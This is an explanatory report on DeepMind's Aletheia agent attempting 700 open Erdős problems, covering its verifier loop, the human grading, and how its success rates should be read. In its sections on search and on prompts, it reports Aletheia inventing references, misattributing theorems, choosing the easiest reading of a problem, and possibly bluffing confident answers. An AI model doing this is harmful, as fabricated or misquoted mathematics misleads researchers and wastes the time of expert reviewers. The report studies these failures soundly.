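# Aletheia's December 2025 run on 700 open Erdős problems and what it yielded

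## The Erdős problems and what "open" means in Bloom's database

Erdős problems are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed, alone or with colleagues. Most belong to number theory (the study of whole numbers) or combinatorics (the study of sets, networks and other discrete arrangements). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a public catalogue of them at ErdosProblems.com and marks each one as open or solved. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language, on all 700 problems then marked "open". The agent put forward 212 answers as potentially correct. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that only a handful of those answered the question Erdős had meant, and just four still looked new by early February 2026.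 The significance of those four depends a good deal on what "open" meant in Bloom's database.

### Erdős and his questions

Erdős spent much of his life living out of a suitcase and staying with friends, and he posed problems wherever he went, in papers and in letters. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* puts the number of problems in the thousands. He often promised money for a solution, perhaps $10 or $25 for a small question and sometimes thousands of dollars for one he thought hard or important. He died in 1996, but a foundation still honours the prizes.

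The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and nobody sorted them by level. Some became central to their fields, such as the unit distance problem of 1946, which asks how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. An OpenAI model refuted Erdős's conjectured answer in May 2026. Other problems are closer to passing remarks. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that for the most part a solution to one of these problems has no broader implications. Solutions to obscure problems often go unnoticed because they are rarely worth submitting to a journal and other mathematicians rarely cite them. A problem can therefore stay unsolved for fifty years because everyone who tried it failed, or because nobody with the right tools tried it.

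In 2026 Bloom chose 68 open problems for *FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI's test of AI systems. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if a human found it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The 68 were about a tenth of the problems open that August, which gives some idea of how many are that hard. He was picking representatives, so other problems may well meet the same standard, but the 700 are not all famous conjectures.

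### How the database works

Bloom began collecting the problems in early 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which people had solved and which they had forgotten. He started with a couple of hundred and had ChatGPT write the code for the website. According to Quanta Magazine, he hoped that modern methods would clear away many of the obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

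Every problem has its own page and a number, which appears in names like Erdős-339. The page gives the statement, a status label, any prize, and a commentary on what mathematicians have already proved. Since August 2025 it has also had a comment thread, where anyone can post a reference, an objection or a partial solution.

On Bloom's site, Erdős Problems, the label "open" covers partly solved problems as well as untouched ones. Erdős-143, for example, concerns an infinite list of real numbers greater than 1 in which no whole-number multiple of one entry comes within distance 1 of another entry. Must such a list be sparse? Erdős offered $500 and suggested two precise versions of "sparse". Bloom's commentary credits three mathematicians with proving one version in 2025. The other was still unresolved, so the problem was still labelled "open" on 7 December 2025, in the middle of DeepMind's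 run.

Bloom also edits the problem statements. In the site's FAQ, he explains that he often found Erdős's wording hard to follow or needlessly long, and replaced it with the version he thought clearest. He asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content. Erdős himself left some problems underspecified. In Erdős-872, for example, two players take turns choosing numbers, but Erdős never specified who moves first, which may change the answer. Human readers usually guess what he had in mind, but many of Aletheia's answers relied on readings he can't have intended.

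### What "open" means

Bloom puts a disclaimer on the page of every open problem, saying that the status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that there may be papers he doesn't know about. The FAQ says more bluntly, "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved".

Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University and Mark Sellke of OpenAI give a working definition of "open" in their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, an OpenAI-led report (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025). In practice, they write, it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on Erdős-490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem before he found a 1976 paper that had already solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem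 of P. Erdős", is too general to be much help in a keyword search.

Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, Bloom changed 111 problems in his database from "open" to "solved". Some of these changes only recorded proofs that were already years old, according to Quanta Magazine.

On 31 October 2025, Bloom's site had 1,105 problems, 685 of them open. By the December run, 700 were open. The number rose even though many problems were solved that autumn, because Bloom kept adding new ones. When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper, the site listed 1,179 problems and marked 483 as solved. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a website that tracks the database, shows a slightly lower number of open problems on 17 October 2026, with 645 of 1,221 open or unresolved.

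### The October 2025 episode

The database's listing of solved problems as "open" became a public embarrassment about six weeks before DeepMind's run. In October 2025, Sawhney came across Erdős-339 on the site, and it looked too straightforward to be open. The problem concerns a set A of whole numbers such that every large enough integer is a sum of at most r members of A. The question is whether the sums of exactly r different members of A make up a non-vanishing share of the integers. Sawhney gave a screenshot of the page to GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, which returned a reference to a published solution on the first try.

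He and Sellke then went through the rest of the list and turned up solutions to nine more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the news spread on social media. A modest post about a single problem was followed by one from Sellke about ten problems "listed as open", and then by one from Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, who wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The word "found" caused much of the confusion, because it can mean either locating an existing solution or working out a new one. The Decoder observed that most readers took the posts to mean that the model had produced the proofs itself.

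Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He said that "open" meant only that he personally did not know of a paper solving the problem, and that GPT-5 had found such papers. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying "This is embarrassing." Weil deleted his post and said that he had misunderstood Sellke's, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*.

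The work itself was better than the announcement. In the report of 20 November, Sawhney and Sellke listed ten problems with published solutions and ten more (the posts had said eleven) with notable partial progress in the literature. They had asked GPT-5 about every open problem, each time giving it a link to the problem's page or a screenshot of it and telling it to search for a solution despite the "open" label. They never saw it invent a reference, though it sometimes overstated a partial result.

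Their examples show why people had missed these papers:

- Erdős-515 asks whether, for any entire function f that isn't a polynomial (a function smooth on the whole complex plane), some path runs off to infinity along which the integral of 1/|f|^λ is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper proves a more general theorem about integrals of e^(−F), where F is a "subharmonic" function, one whose value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. The logarithm of |f| is such a function, and putting F = λ log|f| gives back Erdős's integral. The paper mentions neither Erdős nor his problem.
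- Erdős-1043 asks whether the region where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has size at most 1 always casts a shadow of length 2 or less on some straight line. Christian Pommerenke showed in 1961 that the answer is no, with an example whose shadows are all longer than 2.386. He did so in a brief aside between two theorems, relying on an earlier paper of his in German. Even the published review of his article overlooked it.
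- For Erdős-750 the model had to supply a step. The problem asks for a graph (a network of points and links) that no finite number of colours can colour without giving two linked points the same colour, yet in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links among them. A 1982 paper builds graphs in which any m points contain a two-colourable part with at least (1 − ε)m points. The larger colour class of that part has at least (1 − ε)m/2 points and no internal links, which gives a partial answer to the problem. GPT-5 made this small deduction unprompted.

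The search found only ten solutions from roughly 700 queries, and nobody could tell how many published solutions it had missed. It did miss some, since Aletheia's December run found several more.

The row brought people to the site. Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others also began to note on a problem's page when GPT-5 and other models had searched for a solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a post a "soft certificate" that no published solution is likely to exist. Tao already kept a shared online database of the problems, and his messages in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025) show that it was logging changes of status by September 2025. As claims about AI increased, he added a public wiki page that records what AI tools had contributed to each problem. Scientific American reported that, according to that page, AI had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved"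 column between October and February 2026, mostly through literature search. That is around 25 a month, compared with five or six a month over the previous twenty months.

In a discussion in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2026), Yaël Dillies summarized the message of DeepMind's paper as "Thomas Bloom doesn't know every single relevant article that has ever been published". A few days later, Bloom explained there that he now takes the status labels from the shared records so that other people can update them. The label "open" therefore depends less on his judgment alone than it used to.

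### Proofs in ordinary language and proofs in Lean

An open problem can be settled either by finding an old paper that solves it or by writing a new proof, which somebody then has to check. Mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language mixed with formulas, skip the steps they expect a reader to fill in, and rely on that reader to notice if a step fails. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author spells out every definition and step in code, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the ones before.

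Writing a proof and translating it into Lean are different skills. In a project described in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini Deep Think, the reasoning system on which Aletheia is built, wrote the original proof, and Anthropic's Claude Code did much of the translation into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel then guaranteed, as neither model could, that the proof establishes the statement as coded. For an Erdős problem, somebody still has to judge whether the coded statement matches the problem Erdős posed.

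Aletheia works in ordinary language, so its answers came with no such guarantee, and people had to read them. But DeepMind could use the entire list. A search for Lean proofs needs problems already stated in Lean, and many pages had no such statement. Of seven related problems that Erdős Problems displayed together on 7 December, only Erdős-143 had a Lean statement. Another DeepMind team that searched for Lean proofs in 2026 had 353 open problems to work with.

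### Why DeepMind ran the whole list

By the end of 2025, the public had heard about many AI successes on Erdős problems and almost nothing about the failures. Feng and colleagues object to this one-sided evidence and say it is why they published the figures for the whole run. If a model solves ten problems, readers need to know whether it tried twelve or 700. They can't learn that from announcements of successes, but they can from a count of every answer on a fixed list of problems.

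The run and its publication went as follows:

- 2–9 December 2025: DeepMind runs Aletheia on the 700 open problems.
- 21 December 2025: the first human screening of the answers is essentially complete.
- 29 January 2026: Feng and colleagues submit their paper. A second version follows on 2 February.
- 5 February 2026: a third version moves the answer to Erdős-935 from the new results to the already known ones, after Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, points out that he had posted the same construction there in November.
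- 11 February 2026: DeepMind announces the work in a post by Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*. A broader paper on Aletheia, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, had come out within the preceding week, and its authors revised it in March.

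## How Aletheia turned 700 problems into 212 candidate answers

A language model can write something that looks like a proof for each of 700 problems within days. Checking even one takes an expert substantial time, and few people can do it for any given problem. Feng and colleagues judged that they couldn't grade 700 attempted proofs, so they had Aletheia filter them first. Of the 700 attempts, 212 (about 30%) passed its internal check and became the candidate answers.

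### The loop

Gemini Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, and exploring more of them takes more computing power, or "compute". *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deep Think's score on Olympiad-style problems rose as the team increased compute by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. Its score on doctoral-level exercises also rose but stayed much lower, and mathematicians who tried the model found it too prone to mistakes and invented facts for long arguments. The team decided that more compute wouldn't be enough and built an agent around the model.

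The agent has three parts, and each makes its own series of calls to a Gemini base model:

1. The generator drafts a complete solution in ordinary language.
2. The verifier reads the draft and gives one of three verdicts, which Luong and Mirrokni set out in a flowchart. A correct solution goes straight to the output. One that needs minor fixes goes to the reviser. A critically flawed one goes back to the generator, which starts again.
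3. The reviser repairs the draft and returns it to the verifier.

The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or when the number of attempts reaches a preset limit. The amount of computation therefore varies widely between problems, since an easy problem may take one pass and a hard one many.

Researchers outside DeepMind have also combined a solver with a verifier. Feng and colleagues point to Huang and Yang, who did so by hand in 2025 and got GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems.

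### What the prompts left out

Each of the 700 prompts contained one problem from Bloom's database but left out the site's conventions for interpreting certain technical terms. According to Feng and colleagues, Aletheia often mixed up different valid meanings of these terms as a result.

One such term is "convolution", a way of combining two functions f and g on the whole numbers. The additive kind, evaluated at n, adds up f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n. The Dirichlet kind does the same over pairs with ab = n. If f and g always equal 1, the additive convolution at 6 counts the ways to write 6 as an ordered sum of two positive whole numbers, which is 5. The Dirichlet convolution counts the divisors of 6, which is 4. A proof about one usually implies nothing about the other. "Completeness" of a set of numbers caused similar trouble because it has a strong and a weak sense.

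A verifier that works from the same prompt can't catch this kind of mistake. It can confirm that a proof establishes the statement under some reading, but it has no more information than the generator about which reading the database uses. Aletheia could look up the conventions on the web, but that evidently didn't prevent the confusion. Putting the definitions in every prompt would have been an easy precaution, though it wouldn't have helped with faulty statements or with the agent's tendency to choose whichever reading was easiest to answer.

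### Why the verifier is separate

Feng and colleagues found that their model overlooked flaws while writing a solution. It could recognize those flaws afterwards if the researchers separated the finished solution from the reasoning that had produced it and added suitable instructions.

One explanation is that training encourages the model to guess or bluff. If a confident wrong answer sometimes earns a reward and a blank never does, the model will learn to produce something that looks finished. The other explanation is that the long reasoning trace the model writes before its answer biases that answer. A language model chooses each word based on the text so far, so several pages that treat a false step as true make a false conclusion more probable. A verifier that doesn't see the trace avoids that bias.

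These explanations suggest different remedies. If bluffing is the problem, changing the task from solving to fault-finding should help, even with the old reasoning still in view. If the trace is the problem, removing it should help, even without new instructions. Aletheia does both, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. Feng and colleagues don't try to decide between them.

Neither remedy does much about errors that the base model would make every time. The generator and the verifier both rely on Gemini, so they are likely to miss some of the same errors. In the December run, human graders reached a verdict on 200 of the 212 candidates and found 137 of those fundamentally flawed, even though the verifier had accepted them.

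*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) documents one such failure from February 2026, when DeepMind ran two newer versions of Aletheia on FirstProof, a set of ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not yet published. On Problem 7, one version's proof relied on the claim that a space must have an even Euler characteristic if it has a symmetry that swaps all its points in pairs. (For a polyhedron, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces.) The natural argument is that the symmetry folds the space onto another with half the Euler characteristic. But this works only if the space is finite in a suitable sense, and the proof didn't justify that assumption.

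The verifier approved the proof anyway. DeepMind then ran a second check, prompting Gemini to act as a journal's peer reviewer and go through the solution line by line. Gemini rated the proof "fixable" and produced a revised version, which experts still judged critically flawed. The second check was of some use, since it rejected an answer to Problem 3 that the other version of Aletheia had submitted.

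OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had difficulty with the same proof, according to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which presents an AI checking agent and uses Aletheia's two answers to Problem 7 as a case study. GPT-5.4 struggles to write a precise refutation of the faulty step, partly because explicit counterexamples are hard to find online. It is also liable to report a gap where there isn't one, because specialists assume that the groups of symmetries in the question are "linear" without saying so, and a checker may not know this custom. To test whether their agent could find the real error, the researchers cut the answer down to its first argument and stated the assumption explicitly.

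Lean would have exposed gaps like this one. Kevin Barreto, a co-author on the Erdős project, wrote in a forum thread started by Asher (2026), *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, that he had pushed hard to have AI translate the answers into Lean. He said the idea was "shot down" because of the effort needed to check that the translated statements were right. Joseph Myers had argued in the same thread that Lean could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 technically correct ones, though it would be less help in showing whether a result was interesting. He added that an agent able to detect its own mistakes could try again.

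Myers has a point about the 137, which took up a lot of the graders' time. But only a tiny proportion of research mathematics exists in Lean, so someone may first have to translate any published theorem a proof relies on, and many of Aletheia's answers relied on the literature. Lean also wouldn't have flagged a correct proof of the wrong statement, and 50 of the 63 technically correct answers were of that kind.

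### The value of returning nothing

Aletheia can end a run without an answer if it doesn't find a solution that its verifier accepts. In the FirstProof test, it did this by either outputting "No solution found" or returning nothing before the time limit. Feng and colleagues call this self-filtering a key design principle, and they see reliability as the main obstacle to wider use of AI in research mathematics. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solved problems in exchange for more accurate answers, because experts have so little time to check them.

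In the December run, the filter cut the reading by about 70%, from 700 attempts to 212 candidates. Graders eventually found 13 answers that addressed the intended problem, or about one for every 16 candidates. If those were the only good answers among all 700 attempts, somebody reading everything would have found one in 54.

The internal check may also have rejected correct proofs. The team didn't grade the 488 attempts that failed it, so nobody knows how many good answers the base model produced beyond the 13 that survived.

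### Search, and citations that don't check out

Research problems often depend on published theorems, so Aletheia can use Google Search and browse the web. Feng and colleagues found that without such tools, the model frequently invented its sources. For example, it answered a question about a particular pretzel knot using "Theorem 3.1" of a nonexistent 2013 paper that it attributed to C. Livingston and S. Naik, with a journal, volume and page numbers.

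Internet access alone didn't stop the model from inventing references, so the team had to train it extensively to use its tools. After that, it made up far fewer titles and authors, but its errors became subtler, and it would cite a real paper for a result that the paper doesn't contain.

Their example is a question about the divisors of a whole number n, listed in increasing order. The question is whether, for almost all n, the number of neighbouring pairs with no common factor becomes arbitrarily large compared with the number of different primes dividing n. The model's answer relied on a "classical result" by Galambos from 1976. According to the model, this result shows that for almost all n, every prime factor beyond some fixed position, in increasing order, is larger than the product of all the smaller ones. The paper it cited, Galambos's *The sequences of prime divisors of integers*,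 exists but doesn't contain that result.

The theorem supposedly cited would supply nearly all of the proof. The primes 2, 3, 7 and 43 have the property described, since 3 is more than 2, 7 is more than 2 × 3, and 43 is more than 2 × 3 × 7. Their product is 1,806, whose divisors begin 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 21, 42, 43. In the full list, the only neighbours without a common factor are (1, 2), (2, 3), (6, 7) and (42, 43), one pair for each prime. If almost all numbers behaved like this, the number of such pairs would stay close to the number of prime factors, and the answer to the question would essentially be no.

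Search improved Aletheia's references on the whole, but the bad ones that remained took longer to detect. A quick search can expose an invented paper, but to catch a misquoted one, somebody has to get the paper and read it closely enough to be sure that the theorem isn't there, perhaps under different notation. The fuller paper lists misrepresented references among the agent's common failures, even with search, so Luong and Mirrokni overstated the benefit when they wrote in the announcement that search and browsing prevent "spurious citations and computational inaccuracies".

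Aletheia could also run calculations in Python, but Feng and colleagues found that this reduced computational errors only marginally. They take this to mean that Gemini already calculated well and that further gains may need more specialized tools.

### Benchmark scores and open problems

DeepMind tested Aletheia on two sets of problems with known solutions, and human experts graded the results. One, IMO-ProofBench Advanced, has 30 problems in the style and difficulty of the IMO. Aletheia scored 93% on it without any tools, and 96% on the 29 problems it answered. Plain Deep Think, with the same base model, reached about 90% at most, according to Luong and Mirrokni.

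Those figures have changed since the announcement. In the 11 February version of the paper, Feng and colleagues reported a score of 95.1%, or 98.3% on the problems answered. The March version has the lower numbers and reports 95% for a newer base model from February 2026.

FutureMath Basic is DeepMind's internal collection of doctoral-level exercises. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of them and got more than 82% of its answers right. In the announcement's chart, Aletheia's overall score is about 46%, compared with 38% for Deep Think's best result.

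One of the exercises concerns the Potts model from statistical physics, in which each of many particles is in one of q states and particles in the same state attract each other. When the attraction is weak, the particles spread evenly over the states. The task is, in effect, to find how strong the attraction can get before the even spread stops being optimal. Aletheia reduced this to a comparison between the even spread and one in which a single state dominates, and found that the two are equally good when the attraction strength is 2(q − 1)/(q − 2) × log(q − 1). Deep Think made negligible progress on the exercise. But Aletheia used search and cited a 2005 paper for one of the steps, whereas Deep Think ran its benchmark tests with tools switched off. Some of the eight-point gap on FutureMath Basic may therefore come from search.

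The accuracy on open Erdős problems was much lower, as the following table shows.

| Test | Base model | Problems answered | Accuracy on graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced | January 2026 | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| FutureMath Basic | January 2026 | under 60% | over 82% |
| FirstProof, first run | February 2026 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| FirstProof, second run | January 2026 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6, one of them disputed |
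| Open Erdős problems | November 2025 | 212 of 700 | 31.5% technically correct, 6.5% meaningfully correct |

The base model explains part of the difference. The December run used one from November 2025, which Feng and colleagues describe as "substantially weaker" than January's. They had also improved other parts of the agent by the time of FirstProof. The 93% therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the system that attempted the Erdős problems.

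The supply of solvable problems also matters, probably more. Suppose a verifier approves 90% of correct proofs and 10% of incorrect ones. On a test where half the drafts are correct, 90% of the proofs it approves will be correct. On a list of open problems where only 2% of the drafts are correct, that share falls to about 16%. These numbers are invented, but the same effect occurs with any imperfect filter. Unlike a benchmark, which consists of problems somebody has already solved, Bloom's open list contains what was left after people removed the problems they knew to be solved.

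Repeated attempts make a wrong proof more likely to pass. When a flawed proof fails the check, Aletheia revises it or starts over, and each new version has another chance of passing. On a problem that the model can't solve, a proof can pass only if the verifier misses a mistake. If a wrong proof has a 5% chance of approval each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.

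Many Erdős problems can be read in several ways, unlike benchmark problems, which are usually written to have one meaning. This raises the share of answers that count as technically correct, because an unintended reading is often easy to prove. So the 6.5% is the right figure to compare with the benchmark scores.

FirstProof comes closest to connecting the two. Its questions came from current research, and most experts accepted nine of the twelve answers from the two runs. Feng and colleagues see this as a promising improvement on the December version. The improvement may well be real, but the problems changed along with the agent, since mathematicians had already proved every FirstProof statement. Ten problems are also too few for a precise estimate.

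### Would plain Deep Think have done as well?

To find out how much the loop contributed, DeepMind gave plain Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems for which Aletheia had produced meaningfully correct answers, using the same prompts and base model. Feng and colleagues report that Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 and used, on average, almost exactly twice as much compute per problem as Aletheia. It missed Erdős-591, 705, 992, 1040 and 1105.

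Of Aletheia's 13 successes, five were solutions it found in published work and eight were arguments it worked out itself. Deep Think solved only one of the first five, Erdős-333, but seven of the other eight, missing Erdős-1040. So Aletheia's advantage on this set lay mostly in finding existing solutions. That may be due more to its training in search than to the verifier that DeepMind emphasizes.

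The choice of problems also favours Aletheia. DeepMind chose them because Aletheia had solved them, so Aletheia was guaranteed 13 out of 13 and Deep Think could at best tie. Problems that only Deep Think would have solved were left out. Even a second run of Aletheia might have scored below 13, because these systems' answers vary from run to run. If it had a 60% chance of solving each problem again, it would be expected to solve about 8, the same as Deep Think.

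The compute figures have a similar problem. Aletheia stops as soon as its verifier approves an answer, so its successful runs tend to use less compute. The average excludes the 488 problems with no candidate answer, which presumably used much more of the total.

DeepMind then compared the two systems on the prompts behind five research papers to which its AI had contributed. Deep Think essentially reproduced the contributions to three of them, though one of its bounds was weaker than Aletheia's. It failed on all three prompts for the paper with the most autonomous mathematics, a calculation of constants called eigenweights, and on the more important of two prompts for another paper. This time both systems used about the same total compute. Deep Think's failures are better evidence that the loop helps with difficult arguments, but DeepMind again picked the prompts because its AI had already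 succeeded on them. A fair test would run both systems on a random sample of the 700 problems and have people grade all the answers without knowing which system produced them.

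## How people graded the 212 answers

When the run ended on 9 December 2025, DeepMind had 212 answers that Aletheia's verifier had accepted, and too few specialists to read them all closely. Feng and colleagues graded them in stages. Mathematicians on the team, most of them working outside their own fields, screened the answers quickly and kept 27. The team's specialists then studied those 27 carefully, consulting outside experts when a solution was correct but might not be new. They judged that 13 answers correctly addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask.

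### From 212 answers to 27

The team had essentially finished the quick screening by 21 December, 12 days after the run. The paper credits 18 of its 24 authors with mathematical contributions. If those 18 had split the reading equally, each would have had about 12 answers, or one a day. That is very fast for research mathematics, where peer review typically takes more than a year. Feng and colleagues say they put speed first and accepted that some judgments might be less reliable.

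The screening was meant to remove incorrect solutions, but it must have removed correct ones too. In the final count, 63 answers were technically correct, meaning valid under some reading of the problem. Only 27 answers reached the specialists, so at least 36 of the 63 had already been removed. Presumably the screeners could see that many of these relied on an unintended reading of the problem.

The specialists had to determine whether each remaining answer's proof worked, whether it addressed the intended problem, and whether somebody had already published it. These questions require different knowledge. A number theorist can check a proof line by line without knowing what Erdős wrote in some other paper, or whether a geometer proved the same result under another name in 1981. Feng and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that checking the proofs was easier than working out what the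 problems meant and searching the literature, which was the longest and most laborious step.

### The final grades

The team reached a clear verdict on 200 of the 212 answers.

| Grade | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |
| Ambiguous | 12 | not counted |

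The 50 in the second row had no mathematical value because they relied on readings that missed Erdős's intent.

Feng and colleagues marked 12 answers as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Erdős-1089 shows how a question can be partly open-ended. Its first part calls for an estimate of a certain quantity but doesn't specify how accurate the estimate should be. A problem with only that part would leave the grader to decide what counts as an answer. The second part is whether a particular limit exists, which gives the grader something definite to check. The 6.5% success rate would fall to 6.1% if all 12 ambiguous answers were failures and rise to 11.8% if all were successes, though nothing suggests that they were so much better than the rest.

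The team counted answers as correct even if they had minor inaccuracies or omissions, which it repaired for the paper. Its notes identify a definite error in the raw output for six of the 13. For Erdős-652, Aletheia cited a published theorem with the wrong exponents, but the argument still worked with the right ones. For Erdős-1105, it invented publication details for an unpublished paper. For both Erdős-654 and Erdős-1040, it answered one question correctly and a related one incorrectly, and the team omitted the incorrect part. A journal referee might well treat a human author's manuscript the same way, but a reader who took these six outputs at face value would have picked up some false mathematics.

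### The 13 meaningfully correct answers

Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 by how the AI had reached its answer and whether anyone had got there before. This is their classification as of the revision of 5 February 2026:

| Category | Meaning | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | The first correct solution, as far as the team could tell | Erdős-652, 1051 | 2 |
| Partial AI solution | The first correct answer to one part of a problem with several parts | Erdős-654, 1040 | 2 |
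| Independent rediscovery | A correct solution that people later found in earlier work, with no sign in the logs that the AI had looked it up | Erdős-397, 659, 935, 1089 | 4 |
| Literature identification | A published solution that the AI found | Erdős-333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

The team claims novelty only for the four answers in the first two rows, down from as many as nine before the literature search was complete. Feng and colleagues call this classification an upper bound on novelty, because further searching can move an answer down the table but is unlikely to move one up.

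### What each success rate measures

The same run gives several success rates, depending on what counts as a success and what it is divided by.

| Result | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 13 of 200 | How often a candidate with a clear verdict answered the intended question |
| 1.9% | 13 of 700 | How often a problem marked "open" led to such an answer, including answers from the literature |
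| 0.6% | 4 of 700 | How often a problem led to an apparently new answer to at least part of it |
| About 16 | 212 ÷ 13 | Candidates that people read for each meaningfully correct answer |
| 53 | 212 ÷ 4 | Candidates that people read for each apparently new answer |

The 6.5% figure is useful to someone deciding whether to read Aletheia's next answer, but it depends heavily on how strict the verifier is. A verifier that rejected half of the flawed answers and kept everything else would have raised the figure to nearly 10%, even though Aletheia would have solved no more problems.

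*LeanMarathon* (2026), which presents an AI system for translating research papers into Lean, cites the 6.5% and describes a complete Lean proof as the way to close the gap. Lean would close only part of it, since it can't flag a correct proof of the wrong statement. If Lean had removed all 137 flawed answers and kept the 63 technically correct ones, the share that answered the intended question would have risen from 6.5% to about 21% (13 of 63). In the forum thread that Asher started, Ralf Stephan said that Erdős was "sloppy with his statements" and relied on hidden assumptions that a translation into Lean has to supply.

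The 1.9% is a yield for the whole list, not the chance that Aletheia can prove an open conjecture. The 13 answers include five solutions that the agent found in published papers. Without them, eight answers remain, or 1.1% of the list. The count of 700 also relies on the database's labels, some of which were wrong. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) observe that a success rate alone can obscure differences between outcomes, and note that the Erdős study separates contributions involving existing literature from other kinds of progress.

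The 0.6% is closest to what most people would mean by "solving open problems", but it's still generous because two of the four answers settle only part of a problem. The rate for complete and apparently new solutions is 2 in 700, or 0.3%. The list also had somewhat fewer than 700 problems that were truly open, though nobody knows exactly how many. Removing the nine that turned out to have earlier solutions barely changes the percentages.

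In a social media post of 17 January, Tao (2026) put the true success rate of AI on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", close to DeepMind's 1.9%. He was praising *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public log of AI attempts at open problems, including failures, run by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. He said that with more than 600 problems still open, even that rate produces an impressive number of AI contributions, though overwhelmingly on the easy problems. The match with DeepMind's figure may be partly luck. The log has separate grades for answers that reproduce a "known" result and for those that meet the wording only on a "technicality". If Tao left both out, DeepMind's 0.6% is the fairer comparison.

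### The disagreement over Erdős-1051

Erdős-1051 asks whether a certain infinite sum is always irrational. Feng and colleagues consider it the most interesting of the four apparently new results, and it is also the one on which their graders disagreed. Of the five mathematicians who read the answer from the December run, four accepted it as correct, allowing for the same kind of minor repairs as elsewhere, and one marked it incorrect.

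The dispute was about one important step, which Aletheia justified by writing that "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply" the result. A linear recurrence is a rule that calculates each term of a sequence by multiplying earlier terms by fixed numbers and adding the results. The best-known example is the Fibonacci rule, in which each term is the sum of the two before it. A comparison theorem says, roughly, that a sequence whose terms never exceed what the rule allows will never rise above the sequence that follows the rule exactly, if it starts no higher.

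For the Fibonacci rule this is easy to prove. If two terms are no larger than the corresponding Fibonacci numbers, their sum can't be larger than the next Fibonacci number, and the argument repeats. But it can fail when the rule involves subtraction. For example, under the rule "three times the last term minus twice the one before", starting from 1 and 1 gives 1 forever, but starting from 0 and 1, which are no larger, gives 3 as the next term. So a reader who accepts "standard comparison theorems" without more detail must either trust that the conditions of some such theorem hold or check them without help from the proof.

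Four of the graders thought the step standard enough to leave out, and the fifth thought it too loose to count as a proof. They still disagreed after debating it. For this problem alone, Feng and colleagues then printed a proof from a different run, which was part of a comparison test on the problems already judged meaningfully correct. They published both outputs in the raw log.

The printed proof contains a minor error of its own, a strict inequality where equality is possible. Barreto later translated the solution into Lean, so there's little reason to doubt that the theorem is true. But if the fifth evaluator was right, the December run produced 12 meaningfully correct answers and three apparently new ones, only one of which fully settled a problem. The replacement proof shouldn't be added to these totals, because the other 699 problems didn't get a second attempt on the same terms. Feng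 and colleagues say only that the replacement came from "another model run", so either Aletheia or plain Deep Think, which also solved Erdős-1051 in the comparison test, could have written it.

Experts were similarly split in February 2026 over one version of Aletheia's solution to FirstProof Problem 8, which was in symplectic geometry. Three outside specialists approved it, but a mathematician inside Google had reservations, so Feng and colleagues asked for more opinions. They ended up with seven, from four specialists and three mathematicians in neighbouring fields. Five accepted the proof, while one specialist and one mathematician from a neighbouring field considered it incomplete.

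Nobody in that group pointed to an error. Most of the seven found parts of two steps vague, and they essentially agreed on the mathematics. They disagreed about whether the gaps were small enough for the proof to meet DeepMind's standard of "publishable after minor revisions". One of those in favour wrote that the solution wasn't perfect but it was "reasonable to count it as a correct proof".

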